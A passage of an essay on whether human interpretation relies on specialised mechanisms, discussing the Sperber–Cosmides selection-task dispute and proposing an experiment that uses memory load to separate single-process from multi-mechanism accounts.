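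Evidence for specialisation is harder to find in what people conclude. In Wilson and Sperber's example, someone who notices a friend's empty glass may conclude that she *might* like a drink. If she deliberately waves the glass at him, he can normally conclude that she *would* like one. A general Bayesian process would produce the same difference without a special rule for messages, since people who want a drink are much more likely to wave a glass than people who don't.

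The selection task has produced a similar dispute. Leda Cosmides and her colleagues attribute good performance on some social rules to a specialised mechanism for reasoning about social contracts. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, reply that people's ordinary comprehension of the rule usually determines their choices before any such mechanism can operate. The cholera result supports their reply, because a mechanism that detects only cheats wouldn't lead people to check who had been immunized. Cosmides could answer that the mechanism doesn't operate once a rule is no longer in force.

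tsvibt suggests a further possibility for self-interpretation, which is that it may be a class of mechanisms that evolved for the same purpose, not a single part of the brain. This could be true of interpretation in general. Birds and insects evolved wings separately, but both have to produce lift, and a theory of lift applies to both. A general theory of interpretation would then describe a shared problem and the trade-offs in solving it, such as the one between saving memory and keeping track of uncertainty. If the cases share only a word, even those trade-offs should differ from one case to the next.

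An experiment could ask the same people to interpret a blurred picture, an ambiguous remark, a stranger's odd behaviour and one of their own past choices, sometimes while remembering a long number. If a single process handles all four tasks, people who commit early to an interpretation on one should tend to do so on the others. If several mechanisms solve the same problem, remembering the number should make people commit earlier on every task, but the same people needn't be the quickest each time. If the tasks share only the word "interpretation", there is no reason to expect either pattern. Impatient people might commit early on everything even if the processes were separate, so the experimenters would also have to measure impatience on a task that involves no interpreting.
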